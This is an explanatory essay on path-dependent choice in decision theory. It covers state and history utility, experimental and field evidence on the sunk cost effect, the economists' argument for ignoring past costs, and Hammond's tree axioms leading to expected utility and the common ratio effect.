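# Choices that depend on the past: sunk costs, reference points and forward-looking utility

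## What it means for a choice to depend on the past

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose given what it wants and believes. On the standard picture, the agent compares what would follow from each option and takes the best, and how it came to face those options matters only as evidence about what will follow. People often seem to choose otherwise. They sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket, refuse to sell a mug for more than they would have paid for it, and keep promises to the dead. These choices look path dependent. A choice is path dependent if the agent chooses differently in two situations that offer the same options, the same information and the same future states of the world, but that it reached in different ways. People disagree about whether such choices are mistakes, and the dispute is hard to follow without an exact account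 of which choices are path dependent.

### Preference, outcome and utility

An agent prefers option B to option A when it judges B more desirable or more worthy of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists two conditions that theorists usually place on such judgments. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, even if it judges them equally good. Transitivity requires that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. When both conditions hold for a finite set of options, one can rank the options from worst to best and give each a number, called its utility, so that better options have higher numbers.

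Numbers of that kind record only an order. To measure how much better one thing is than another, the encyclopedia uses lotteries. Suppose someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive, and satisfy two further axioms, chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change any choice.

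Utility is assigned to outcomes, but the theorem does not specify what an outcome is. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires an outcome to specify everything the agent cares about. *Aggregating utility across time* allows an outcome to reflect any aspect of a sequence of choices that matters to the agent when it chooses. So an outcome could be the state of the world at some later time, or the whole course of events, including the past.

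### States and histories

A world-state is a full description of how things are at one time. It contains no record of how they came about except what is still physically present, such as a receipt, a scar or a memory. A history is a whole sequence of states, choices and chance events, either up to some point or to the very end. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) gives two definitions of coherence for an agent's behavior over time, one based on world-states and the other on whole histories, which it calls world-trajectories. The essay's author later added a note doubting that these definitions are useful, but the distinction between world-states and histories does not depend on them.

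Let h be the history up to the moment of choice, and f a sequence of world-states that might follow. A state utility assigns a number to each world-state, and the value V(f) of a future depends only on those numbers; it could be their sum, for example. An agent deciding what to do next therefore values two histories equally if they lead to the same future states. A history utility W(h, f) assigns a number to the whole sequence, including the past, so it may assign different values to two histories even when they lead to the same future states.

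Some ordinary goals need a history utility. The essay's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year doesn't settle whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Another example is a musician who wants to play a great song in full, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. History utility is a permissive notion, because any behavior fits some history utility function. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* attaches utility to final states, and the theorem has content mainly where an agent acts early to influence a later final state.

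Forward-looking choice now has an exact definition. Let C(h) be the set of options that the agent is willing to take after history h (a set, because ties happen). The agent's choice is forward-looking if the following holds for any two histories h and h′:

If h and h′ end in the same world-state, with the same options and the same information, then C(h) = C(h′).

Choices are path dependent when they violate this condition, meaning that the agent chooses differently after two histories that leave it with the same state, options and information.

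An agent that maximizes the expectation of a state utility always meets the condition. After h, the expected utility of an option a is

EU(a | h) = Σ P(f | a, state and information after h) × V(f),

where the sum runs over the possible futures. Put h′ in place of h, with the same state, options and information, and nothing on the right-hand side changes. The ranking of the options therefore stays the same too. A standard mathematical model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process, has this feature built in. In the definition that the study notes *(Sequential) decision problems* give, rewards agree whenever two histories share their last state, and a strategy is "stationary" if it depends on the current state only.

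An agent can have a history utility without being path dependent. Imagine a man who values having had a happy childhood, and whose utility W(h, f) = G(h) + V(f) is the sum of one number for his past and another for his future. Nothing he can do now alters G(h), which adds the same constant to each of his options, so he chooses exactly as he would if he cared about the future alone. In *Separability*, Weirich (2015) states the relevant condition. The future is separable from the past when, for any two futures f₁ and f₂ and any two pasts h and h′, the agent prefers h followed by f₂ to h followed by f₁ if and only if it prefers h′ followed by f₂ to h′ followed by f₁. Weirich gives the example of a diner who prefers a sandwich with cheese to one without, whether the meat is ham or beef, so that the choice of cheese is separable from the choice of meat. The past can change a choice through the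 agent's preferences only if it changes how the agent ranks the futures still available.

### A half-built boat

Suppose a boatyard sells a half-built boat on the toss of a coin. On heads the buyer gets it for nothing, and on tails she pays 90. Either way, finishing the boat costs 30 more, the finished boat sells for 20, and an unfinished one is worth nothing. A decision tree sets such a problem out in order, with a branch for every choice and every chance event and an outcome at the end of each branch:

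- Heads. The buyer has spent 0.
  - She finishes the boat. Total: 0 − 30 + 20 = −10.
  - She stops. Total: 0.
- Tails. The buyer has spent 90.
  - She finishes the boat. Total: −90 − 30 + 20 = −100.
  - She stops. Total: −90.

Under a state utility that counts money, the buyer should stop in both cases. From either choice point, finishing brings −10 and stopping brings 0. Including the 90 changes these totals to −100 and −90, so finishing is still worse by 10. Pannell Discussions' *Thinking like an economist 14* (2005) makes the point with a faulty CD that its owner could exchange. Exchanging it brings the same benefit, a working CD, whether she spent a lot of money and effort on getting the disc or very little, and she bears that cost whether or not she exchanges it.

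The buyer now has a history utility that subtracts a further 0.2 for every unit spent on a boat she abandons. After heads, stopping is still worth 0 and finishing −10, so she stops. After tails, stopping is worth −90 − 18 = −108 and finishing is still worth −100, so she finishes. She finishes whenever she has already spent more than 50. The 90 is a sunk cost, a cost already paid that no available option can recover, and she honors it. Bass, in *Sunk Costs*, defines honoring sunk costs as treating having incurred a cost as a reason for action, apart from any consideration of expected consequences.

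The same tree illustrates a rule about choices within a tree that decision theorists call separability. It requires the tails buyer to make her last decision as she would if that decision were the whole problem. The rule is a little stronger than a ban on path dependence. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) describe it as independence both from history and from possibilities that the agent can no longer reach. A heads buyer who finished the boat out of relief that she had escaped paying 90 would break the rule, even though she never paid anything.

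### Three lookalikes

The boat example is artificially simple. Outside such examples, past events nearly always have effects that matter for the future, and an agent who responds to those effects is forward-looking, even if she seems to be responding to the past itself.

The past can affect a choice by changing how much money the buyer has left. Suppose each buyer began with 100. The tails buyer has 10 left and cannot pay the 30 to finish the boat, even if it would sell for 200. She stops where the heads buyer continues, but only because she has fewer options. Wealth can also matter when a person can afford every option. Someone who has just won $1,000,000 will probably care less about other cash prizes, as the 2019 essay on coherent behavior points out. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) includes limits on money and time among the ordinary reasons why people respond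 to what they have already spent.

Past choices also leave people with knowledge. A woman who spent the 90 building the hull herself has probably learned whether the timber is sound, and if she carries on where a newcomer would quit, this knowledge may be the reason. Baliga and Ely argue in *Mnemonomics* that the amount spent can itself be evidence about future profits. Information can also explain behavior that looks pointless. A traveler who leaves a good place for a bad one and then comes back may have learned something on the way that was worth the trip.

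The past also changes the physical world, including the agent's own body. Suppose the finished boat sells for 50 instead of 20, and building one from scratch costs 120. Someone who has not begun would lose 70 by building one, so she stays out. Someone who has already spent 90 gains 20 by finishing. Her reason to continue is the hull in the yard, and she would have the same reason if she had found it there, though an onlooker might think she continues because she has spent so much. Hunger and skill work in the same way. A diner who has just eaten turns down a meal she would have accepted an hour earlier, and a trained welder takes jobs that a novice should refuse. The past also shapes what other people remember, so a past expense can affect what happens next through reputation, a further reason given by McAfee and colleagues.

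Taken literally, this last category covers every case. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* observes that someone who travels in a loop from San Francisco and back never returns to quite the same state. She is older and has new memories, and the sun has moved. If every such difference counts, no two histories end in the same world-state, so no choice is path dependent. Most people would not accept that conclusion. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later looks inconsistent, even though she now remembers refusing the first offer.

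So the definition needs a rule about which differences to ignore. One workable rule is to treat two states as the same if they differ only in traces of the past, such as a memory or a receipt, that affect neither the outcomes of the options nor how good those outcomes would be to live through. Applying the rule takes judgment about what matters in a life, which the axioms of utility theory do not provide. Under this rule, if the tails buyer would brood for months over her wasted 90, the brooding is part of her future, so finishing the boat to avoid it is forward-looking.

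### The test

A choice is path dependent if changing only the agent's history would change the choice. The agent's wealth, options and beliefs about what each option will bring must stay the same, and so must the physical world, including the agent's body and the feelings it can expect.

The boat example comes close to being a test of this kind. If the tails buyer starts with 90 more in her account, both buyers have the same balance when they decide. The hull is the same in both cases, and because a coin toss set the price, the price is no evidence about the boat. Expected regret is the hardest to equalize, since the memory of having paid is exactly what differs between the two buyers.

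Cubitt and colleagues ran such an experiment, with three treatments that gave different groups of people different histories before a decision, and compared what the groups chose. In what they call a "clean and harsh" test, they found no evidence that people violated separability. The concerns behind the design came from theories of risky choice and the psychology of how feelings affect risk-taking, so the result applies more directly to gambles than to half-finished projects. At the least, it is a reason not to assume that a different past will always produce a different choice.

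Three kinds of behavior are the main candidates for real path dependence. First, people honor sunk costs by continuing a project because of what they have already put into it, although Arkes and Blumer write that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions". Second, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they now own or expect. This fits prospect theory, a psychological account of choice that, in Economics Help's summary, attaches value to changes in wealth or welfare rather than to final outcomes. Third, people act on backward-looking reasons, such as a promise, a debt of gratitude or what someone deserves, even when doing so doesn't lead to a better outcome.

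## Sunk costs: what people do and the case for ignoring them

The best-known evidence that people honor sunk costs comes from ten experiments in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). Nine put hypothetical questions to college students, and the other followed theatergoers for a season.

### Ski trips, airplanes and TV dinners

In one question, a student has paid $100 for a weekend ski trip to Michigan and $50 for a trip to Wisconsin that she expects to enjoy more. She then notices that both trips fall on the same weekend, and she can't sell or return either ticket. Of 61 students asked, 33 said they would go to Michigan. Someone who looks only ahead should choose Wisconsin, since the $150 is gone either way. Differences in wealth can't explain the choice of Michigan, because the student has the same amount of money left whichever trip she takes. The question also states which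 trip she expects to enjoy more, which is meant to keep people from treating the price as evidence of quality.

Some students probably didn't take that statement at face value. Arkes and Blumer asked other students to imagine that a radio station had given them a free trip to either place, and that the Michigan trip was worth $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50. Although these students had paid nothing and still expected to prefer Wisconsin, 44 of 86 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer were testing whether it matters whose money is at stake, but the choices also suggest a simpler explanation of the first result, that students assume a $100 trip must be better than a $50 one. The first result was also not very stable. When Arkes and Blumer put the original question to 181 more students, only 61 chose Michigan. Students who had taken economics chose it about as often as those who had not, although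 Tan and Yates (1995) later reported evidence that instruction does help.

The effect looked much larger when the money had gone into a project. Students imagined running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar can't detect. With the project 90% complete, another firm starts selling a faster and far more economical plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish the project. A second group read that the company had spent nothing on such a plane, that the same rival plane was already on the market, and that an employee had suggested using the last $1 million of research funds to develop one. Only 10 of 60 said they would spend the money.

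However, the two groups don't face the same future. For $1 million, the first group gets a $10 million plane, while the second gets a $1 million plane that may well be worse. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and ran the second story again with $10 million in place of $1 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. That made the planes comparable, but the second group now had to pay ten times as much. No version offered students a $10 million plane for $1 million with nothing yet spent, the comparison needed to tell honoring a sunk cost apart from valuing a nearly finished plane.

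Students who had already spent the money also gave the plane a better chance of financial success, 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 among those who had not. A person who expects a project to do better has a forward-looking reason to continue, even if her optimism is unfounded. Arkes and Hutzel, in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, therefore told half of their participants exactly how likely the project was to succeed. Those participants still showed the sunk cost effect, so overoptimism can't fully explain it.

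Another question from the 1985 paper is closer to a clean test. You buy a TV dinner on sale for $3, then invite a friend over and have to pay $5 for a second, identical one. Once both dinners are hot, the friend cancels. You can eat only one, and you can't save the other. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 2 would eat the $3 dinner. The food, the money left and the information are the same either way, so it is hard to see what could explain the 21 other than the price already paid. But these students are using the past only to break a tie, which is very different from giving something up because of it.

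Arkes and Blumer think that people honor sunk costs because they don't want to seem wasteful, and throwing away the $5 dinner seems more wasteful. They also draw on the economist Richard Thaler's explanation that people who are already behind feel a further loss less. Later evidence on waste is mixed. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996 and reproduced two of the three results. In one of those two, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason.

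### Theater tickets

In the theater experiment, a ticket seller at Ohio University charged each of the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket $15, $13 or $8, picked at random. The full price was $15. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who were buying as couples and counted the tickets each of the others used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

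Prices were assigned at random after each buyer had asked for a ticket, so keen theatergoers could not have sorted themselves into the full-price group. Wealth is also an unlikely explanation, since a $2 discount comes to about 6 cents a week over the period. But the price could have affected what people believed about the plays, since a higher price can suggest better quality, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) object in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*. The result is also statistically fragile. Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and their result would miss the usual 5% threshold on a two-tailed test. The $7 discount also did not reduce attendance noticeably more than the $2 discount, though it left people with a much smaller sunk cost.

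### Investments that went badly

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a course of action because it has gone badly. The classic experiment is Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which business students made hypothetical investments in two stages. As Arkes and Blumer summarize it, students who felt responsible for a failed first decision put more money into the same option than students whose first decision had succeeded. One would normally expect people to invest less after a failure.

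The design leaves several forward-looking explanations open. A struggling investment may need more money than a thriving one, and the person who chose it may have a reputation to protect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also point out that experiments of this type don't vary the sunk cost directly. The groups differ in how the first investment turned out.

Experiments that vary the cost itself can show the reverse of the sunk cost bias. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk cost bias in a two-stage task, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues read the results as suggesting that a higher upfront cost reduces commitment. Baliga and Ely also found a reverse bias in their baseline experiment. They found the standard bias only when they limited what participants could remember.

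### Basketball players, cars and penny auctions

Several researchers have looked for sunk-cost effects in markets where people have a lot at stake. Professional basketball teams take turns picking new players in a draft. Staw and Hoang's *Sunk Costs in the NBA* (1995) connects a player's place in the draft with how much he later plays and how long he stays in the league. An early pick costs a team more, so a coach who keeps playing one may be honoring a sunk cost. But the pick also reflects the scouts' opinion of the player, which the coach may still have good reason to trust.

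Ho, Png and Reza studied car owners in Singapore, who need a government license to buy a car. The license's price varies widely over time, so similar buyers can pay very different amounts. Augenblick reports in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* that those who paid more drove more. But nobody assigned the prices at random. People who buy when licenses are expensive may expect to drive more than other buyers, and they would do so even if they ignored what they had paid.

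Augenblick's own study is the most impressive of the field studies. In a penny auction, each bid costs a fixed, nonrefundable fee (75 cents in his data). A bid makes the bidder the leader, raises the price slightly (often by a penny) and adds a little time to a countdown. If the countdown ends before anyone else bids, she wins and pays the current price. Suppose the item is worth $50 more than that price. A bid then breaks even if the chance that nobody bids again is 0.75/50, or 1.5%. In Augenblick's model of rational bidding, once an auction gets going, the chance that a bid wins stays at the break-even level, however much people have already spent.

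Swoopo did far better than this model predicts. Augenblick examined 166,000 of its auctions and found average profit margins above 50%. When the prize was cash, Swoopo took in about twice the value of the prize on average. If people overbid because they enjoy taking risks or winning, they should overbid from the start, but if they are honoring sunk costs, the overbidding should begin near zero and grow as their fees add up. Augenblick found that it grew, and that late in an auction a 75-cent bid had an expected return of only 18 to 24 cents.

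He also had records of individual bidders, so he could compare the same person's behavior at different times. The more she had spent in an auction, the less likely she was to leave it, while money she had spent in other recent auctions made very little difference. This is good evidence against a wealth effect, because a dollar spent in another auction reduces her wealth just as much. By his rough estimate, an extra dollar of a player's own sunk costs had about the same effect as making the item worth a dollar more, though he warns that the estimate may be too high. Two other explanations remain possible. A bidder who badly wants an item on a particular day will both spend more and stay longer, and a bidder may also keep bidding to convince her rivals that she won't give up.

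Gonçalves and Fonseca (2016), in *Learning through simultaneous play*, also found that penny-auction bidders became less likely to drop out as they placed more bids. But the habit seems to fade with practice. Among Augenblick's most experienced players, the effect of sunk costs fell almost to zero, and they could expect small profits.

### Trials in which the price made no difference

If people use things more when they have paid for them, a charity might do more good by selling a health product than by giving it away. A high price could raise the average rate of use through a sunk cost effect, by making buyers feel that they ought to use what they bought. It could also raise the rate without any such effect, by putting off households that would have left the product unused.

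To separate the two, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro gave random surprise discounts to people in Zambia who were buying a chemical that cleans drinking water. Augenblick reports that the discount had no effect on how much of the chemical they used. Cohen and Dupas found no sunk cost effect with mosquito nets, according to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who describe two further trials. Ketel and co-authors studied attendance at extracurricular tutorials and had participants draw their discounts from closed envelopes, so that the price could not be a sign of quality. They found no overall effect among 327 people. Hidalgo and co-authors' study in poor areas of Ecuador is the exception, as it found higher attendance at schools whose students had to pay for their uniforms.

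Laboratory work has also found weak sunk cost effects. Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy*, had people play a computer game in which they dug for treasure on an island and could pay to move to another one. The cost of moving was either high or low, and the researchers expected players to stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach. They tried eleven variations, including different displays and costs, and found a "surprisingly small" effect.

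Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that many earlier studies were too small to detect a modest sunk-cost effect, and that a discount may feel like a gain and so fail to produce the effect. In their online experiment, 1,806 people bought a ticket to a paid counting task and then learned that it cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Everyone knew the possible prices and their probabilities beforehand, so they could not learn anything about the task from the price they drew. The researchers found evidence against the possibility that people were simply working toward a target income. Raising the price by $2 made people spend 1.1 minutes longer on the task, on an average of about 14 minutes. That is 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another), and it narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold even on a one-sided test.

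The same team tested the idea on YouTube, with time as the sunk cost. Across 11,328 videos, they randomly set the wait before viewers could skip an advertisement to 0, 5 or 10 seconds. Longer waits did not make people watch the videos for longer overall, and they led more viewers to leave before the video began. The result is better evidence about the effect's practical value than about whether it exists, because some of the people who sank the most time left before choosing how much to watch.

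Recent experiments on effort have given more support to the sunk cost effect. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) found that when continuing required much more mental effort, people were more likely to continue if they had already put in more. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more after working on something even when stopping would waste nothing, and also when a partner had done the work. They persisted more when they thought the partner could see their choice, which suggests that reputation also matters. But the evidence on effort is mixed too. FORRT's *Sunk-Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, an entry in an atlas of replications, notes that Otto tried three times to reproduce an earlier effect of this kind and failed each time.

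So people probably do honor sunk costs, but much less than the airplane question suggests. In studies with real money and randomly assigned prices, the effect is usually small or undetectable. The main exception is penny auctions, where people face the same decision repeatedly as their costs mount. It may also be a mistake to look for a single effect. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and co-authors as evidence that escalation has many causes, from protecting one's image to lacking information, and not all of them are irrational.

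### Why a past cost cancels

Suppose that two friends have tickets to a football game. One won his in a radio contest, and the other paid $12. A blizzard begins, and the contest winner decides that the game isn't worth the cold. His friend enjoys football no more than he does and hates snow just as much, but insists on going so as not to waste the $12. Arkes and Blumer reply that the $12 is gone whether he goes or not. Their reply rests on a short argument:

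1. A reason to choose one option over another must be a difference between the options.
2. A past cost is the same under every option.
3. So a past cost is no reason to choose one option over another.

Let s be the amount already spent, B the benefit of finishing and c the further cost of finishing. Finishing is worth B − c − s in total and stopping is worth −s. The difference is B − c, which does not depend on s.

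The same holds when the choice is how much to use something. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues model a person who pays a price p for, say, a gym membership and then chooses how much time t to spend at the gym. Her benefit is f(t), and c(t) measures her time and trouble, so she maximizes f(t) − p − c(t). She should keep going until the benefit of one more minute equals the added time and trouble, or f′(t) = c′(t). The price does not appear in this condition because it does not change with t. A member who paid $1,000 should exercise exactly as much as one who paid $10, if they are alike in every other way, including how much money they have left.

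Economists reach the same conclusion from the idea of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up by choosing an option. The friend who goes to the game gives up a warm evening at home. He does not give up the $12, because no choice would bring it back. If he could sell the ticket for $5, going would also cost him that $5, whatever he had paid for it. Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, presents the rule about sunk costs as one conclusion of the theory of opportunity cost. He defends it against the philosopher Robert Nozick and says that economists have regarded it as established for about a century.

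Ignoring sunk costs can lead people to continue as well as to quit. Arkes and Blumer retell a story about Thomas Edison, whose lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s. He could make 25% more lamps while adding only 2% to his costs, because most of the cost of the factory was already sunk. His associates objected to selling the extra lamps for less than the full cost of making a lamp. Edison sold them in Europe anyway, for much more than the added cost, so he was better off.

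### Whether the cost was wasted

The first premise is hard to deny. If two options were alike in every respect that matters, nothing could favor one of them. The second premise is less certain. The friend has spent $12 whatever he does now, but he said that he didn't want to waste it, not that going would get it back. Whether he wastes it may depend on what he does next.

Two examples in Doody's *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* suggest that the amount lost is not what moves people. In the first, a homeowner who has paid for fire insurance feels no pressure to burn her house down to get something for her premiums. In the second, a man asks an opera house to change a $1,000 bill and finds too late that the clerk has given him nine $100 bills and an opera ticket. He has lost $100, and the ticket is worthless unless he goes, but Doody thinks he would feel little pressure to go. A man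 who had bought the same ticket on purpose would feel much more.

The thought is more serious when lives have been lost. People who want to continue a war sometimes argue that otherwise the soldiers already killed will have died in vain. The deaths are as fixed as the $12, but it is natural to think that what they achieved depends partly on how the war ends. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who says that a person who prevents other people's past efforts from having been in vain "redeems" them.

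We can add this concern to the earlier formula by letting w be how much the agent cares about not wasting her past spending. Stopping is now worth −s − w and finishing is still worth B − c − s, so the difference is B − c + w, where s has cancelled but w remains. The boat buyer who finished because she had already spent 90 was making this calculation, with w equal to a fifth of what she had spent.

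A defender of the economists' rule can reply that she is confused about waste. The 90 was lost when she paid it for a hull that was not worth finishing, and going on only adds another 10 to the loss. Likewise, the friend who drives through the blizzard loses his warm evening as well as his $12. This is a good reply to anyone who vaguely thinks that continuing will win something back, which may include most people who sit through bad films.

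The argument doesn't work against someone who understands all this and still cares how the story of her past efforts turns out. To say that soldiers died in vain is to describe a relation between the past and the future. Two futures with the same world-states could differ in whether they made good on earlier sacrifices, if those sacrifices were different. An agent with a state utility can't give weight to such a relation, so for her w is zero and the argument works. An agent with a history utility can, and then the second premise leaves out something she cares about. To show that she is irrational, a defender of the rule needs the further premise that only future consequences can give anyone a reason to choose.

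## The axiom that only future consequences matter

Simply asserting that only future consequences count won't persuade someone who cares what becomes of her past efforts. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that an agent who follows a few principles about decision trees must maximize expected utility. One of those principles requires her to ignore how she arrived at a decision point.

### Rules for choosing in any tree

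In Hammond's decision trees, the agent moves at choice nodes, and each branch at a chance node has a known probability. He calls the outcomes at the ends of the branches "consequences". A behavior rule lists one or more acceptable moves at each choice node of each tree. Given a rule, we can multiply the probabilities along the branches to work out which lotteries over consequences the agent might end up with. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with one prize.

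Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, states three axioms for such rules:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree that one can build from the given consequences, provided that every chance branch has a positive probability.
- Consistency in subtrees: at any node, the agent chooses as she would if the tree from that node on were the whole problem.
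- Consequentialism: what the agent ends up with depends only on what she could have ended up with. If two trees make the same lotteries attainable, her behavior leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever the order of choices and chance events.

These axioms let us construct a ranking from the agent's behavior. We say that x is at least as good as y if she accepts x when x and y are the only attainable lotteries.

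### From trees to expected utility

The ranking is complete because the rule always accepts something. Offered x and y, the agent accepts at least one of them.

Transitivity is harder to prove. We need to show that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Consider three trees that all make x, y and z attainable. Consequentialism implies that the agent accepts the same lotteries in each.

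1. In one tree, she either takes z or moves on to a choice between x and y. If she accepts y here, she must be willing to move on. At the later node she also accepts x, because x is at least as good as y and consistency makes her treat that node as a fresh problem. So whenever she accepts y, she accepts x.
2. In another tree, she either takes x or moves on to a choice between y and z. By the same reasoning, whenever she accepts z, she accepts y, and therefore x as well. Since she must accept something, she accepts x.
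3. In the last tree, she either takes y or moves on to a choice between x and z. She accepts x, so she must be willing to move on and choose x over z. By consistency, x is at least as good as z.

In 1977, Hammond connected consistent choice in decision trees with a complete and transitive ranking, as his abstracts in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* record. Lotito writes in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that Hammond added risk to this argument only in 1988.

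With risk, a single tree is enough to derive the independence axiom. Let p be a probability above 0 and below 1. The agent gets z with probability 1 − p, and otherwise chooses between x and y. By consistency, she accepts x at the choice node exactly when x is at least as good as y. From the start, however, the tree offers just two lotteries: x with probability p and otherwise z, or y with probability p and otherwise z. By consequentialism, she treats them as she would in a direct choice. So

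x is at least as good as y if and only if px + (1 − p)z is at least as good as py + (1 − p)z.

Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. Hammond excludes branches with zero probability because, if p were 0, both mixtures would be z itself, and the agent would have to be indifferent between any x and any y.

These results don't yet guarantee a utility function. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, gives an abstract counterexample, which we can illustrate with a prize and a risk of death. Suppose an agent always prefers the lottery with the lower chance of death, and considers the chance of winning the prize only when the chances of death are equal. Her preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence. But if she assigned death any finite utility, she would accept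 a small enough risk of it for a good chance of the prize, and she never does.

Hammond therefore adds continuity, which prevents tiny changes in probability from abruptly making an acceptable option unacceptable. Continuity guarantees what we assumed in the earlier holiday example, that some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. Independence then lets us replace any consequence inside a larger lottery with an equally good lottery, so the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Conversely, anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies all of Hammond's axioms.

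### One name for two principles

Hammond's term "consequentialism" can confuse readers because many economists use it for separability, which Hammond calls consistency. Sarin and Wakker point out this difference in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*. They add that Hammond's own consequentialism includes dynamic consistency, the requirement to carry out the plan one judged best at the start.

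A more detailed list of principles avoids the confusion. The philosopher Edward McClennen finds four conditions in Hammond's argument in *Consequentialist constructions* (1990): simple reduction, dynamic consistency, separability, and the coincidence of normal and extensive form. The last requires an agent who decides step by step to make the same choices she would have made if she had planned them all in advance. The economist Robin Cubitt lists three principles: reduction of sequential choice, dynamic consistency and separability. Hammond and Zank, in *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty*, derive all three from one consequentialist hypothesis, applied to whole decision trees and their subtrees.

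| Principle | What it requires | Competing names |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | The agent ranks plans as she would rank the lotteries they lead to | Part of Hammond's "consequentialism" |
| Dynamic consistency | She carries out the plan she judged best at the start | Part of Hammond's "consequentialism" |
| Separability | She chooses at each node as if the rest of the tree were the whole problem | Hammond's "consistency"; Sarin and Wakker's "consequentialism" |

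Of the three principles, only separability rules out path dependence. An agent can plan to choose differently after different histories, and then follow that plan, without violating either of the other two.

Even separability rules out path dependence only if the consequences leave out the past. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives an AI-written summary of Hammond's 1988 paper, and Hammond called the summary very good. According to the summary, anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret and sunk costs, has to count as part of a consequence. The boat buyer minds abandoning a hull that cost her 90. If "abandoned a hull that cost 90" is a consequence, she faces a different remaining decision tree from a buyer who got the hull for nothing, and she can finish the boat without breaking any of Hammond's axioms. A critic who faults her has to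 argue separately that her past spending doesn't belong in the description of the consequence.

### Eight pounds or a chance of fourteen

Suppose someone prefers £8 for sure to an 80% chance of £14, but prefers a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8. Many people have preferences like these. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, because the chances of winning in the second pair of options are those in the first pair divided by the same number, here four.

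No utility function fits both preferences. Set the utility of getting nothing at 0. The two preferences then require

u(8) > 0.8 × u(14)

0.2 × u(14) > 0.25 × u(8).

Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8 × u(14) > u(8), which contradicts the first line. The contradiction holds however much she values either sum, so ordinary caution about money can't explain her choices. She violates independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing.

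Now put the choice after a chance event:

- With probability 75%, she gets nothing.
- With probability 25%, she chooses between:
  - £8 for sure;
  - an 80% chance of £14.

Before the chance event, planning to take the £8 gives her a 25% chance of £8. Planning to gamble gives her a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of £14, which she prefers. If she reaches the choice and takes the £8, she abandons the plan she judged best, which violates dynamic consistency. If she gambles, she violates separability, because she would take the £8 if this choice were the whole problem. She could avoid both violations by planning from the start to take the £8, but then she ranks the two plans differently from the equivalent lotteries, which violates reduction.

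If she gambles, her choice is path dependent, because her situation differs from a direct offer of the same choice only in the risk she has already survived. McClennen and the economist Mark Machina both defend agents who choose this way. Hill (2020) argues instead that the standard formulation of dynamic consistency is wrong, and that a better one does not conflict with preferences that violate expected utility.

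An expected utility maximizer never faces this problem, because her plan at the start matches her later choice (Sarin and Wakker 1998). In this tree, the chance event multiplies the expected utility of both options by 0.25, which can't change their ranking.

Cubitt and colleagues used these amounts and probabilities in the experiment that found no evidence against separability. One group chose straight away. Another group first had to pick one square out of eight, six of which would have ended the game. A third group had to pick six squares out of eight, one at a time, without hitting the single losing one. Both of these groups had a 25% chance of reaching the choice.

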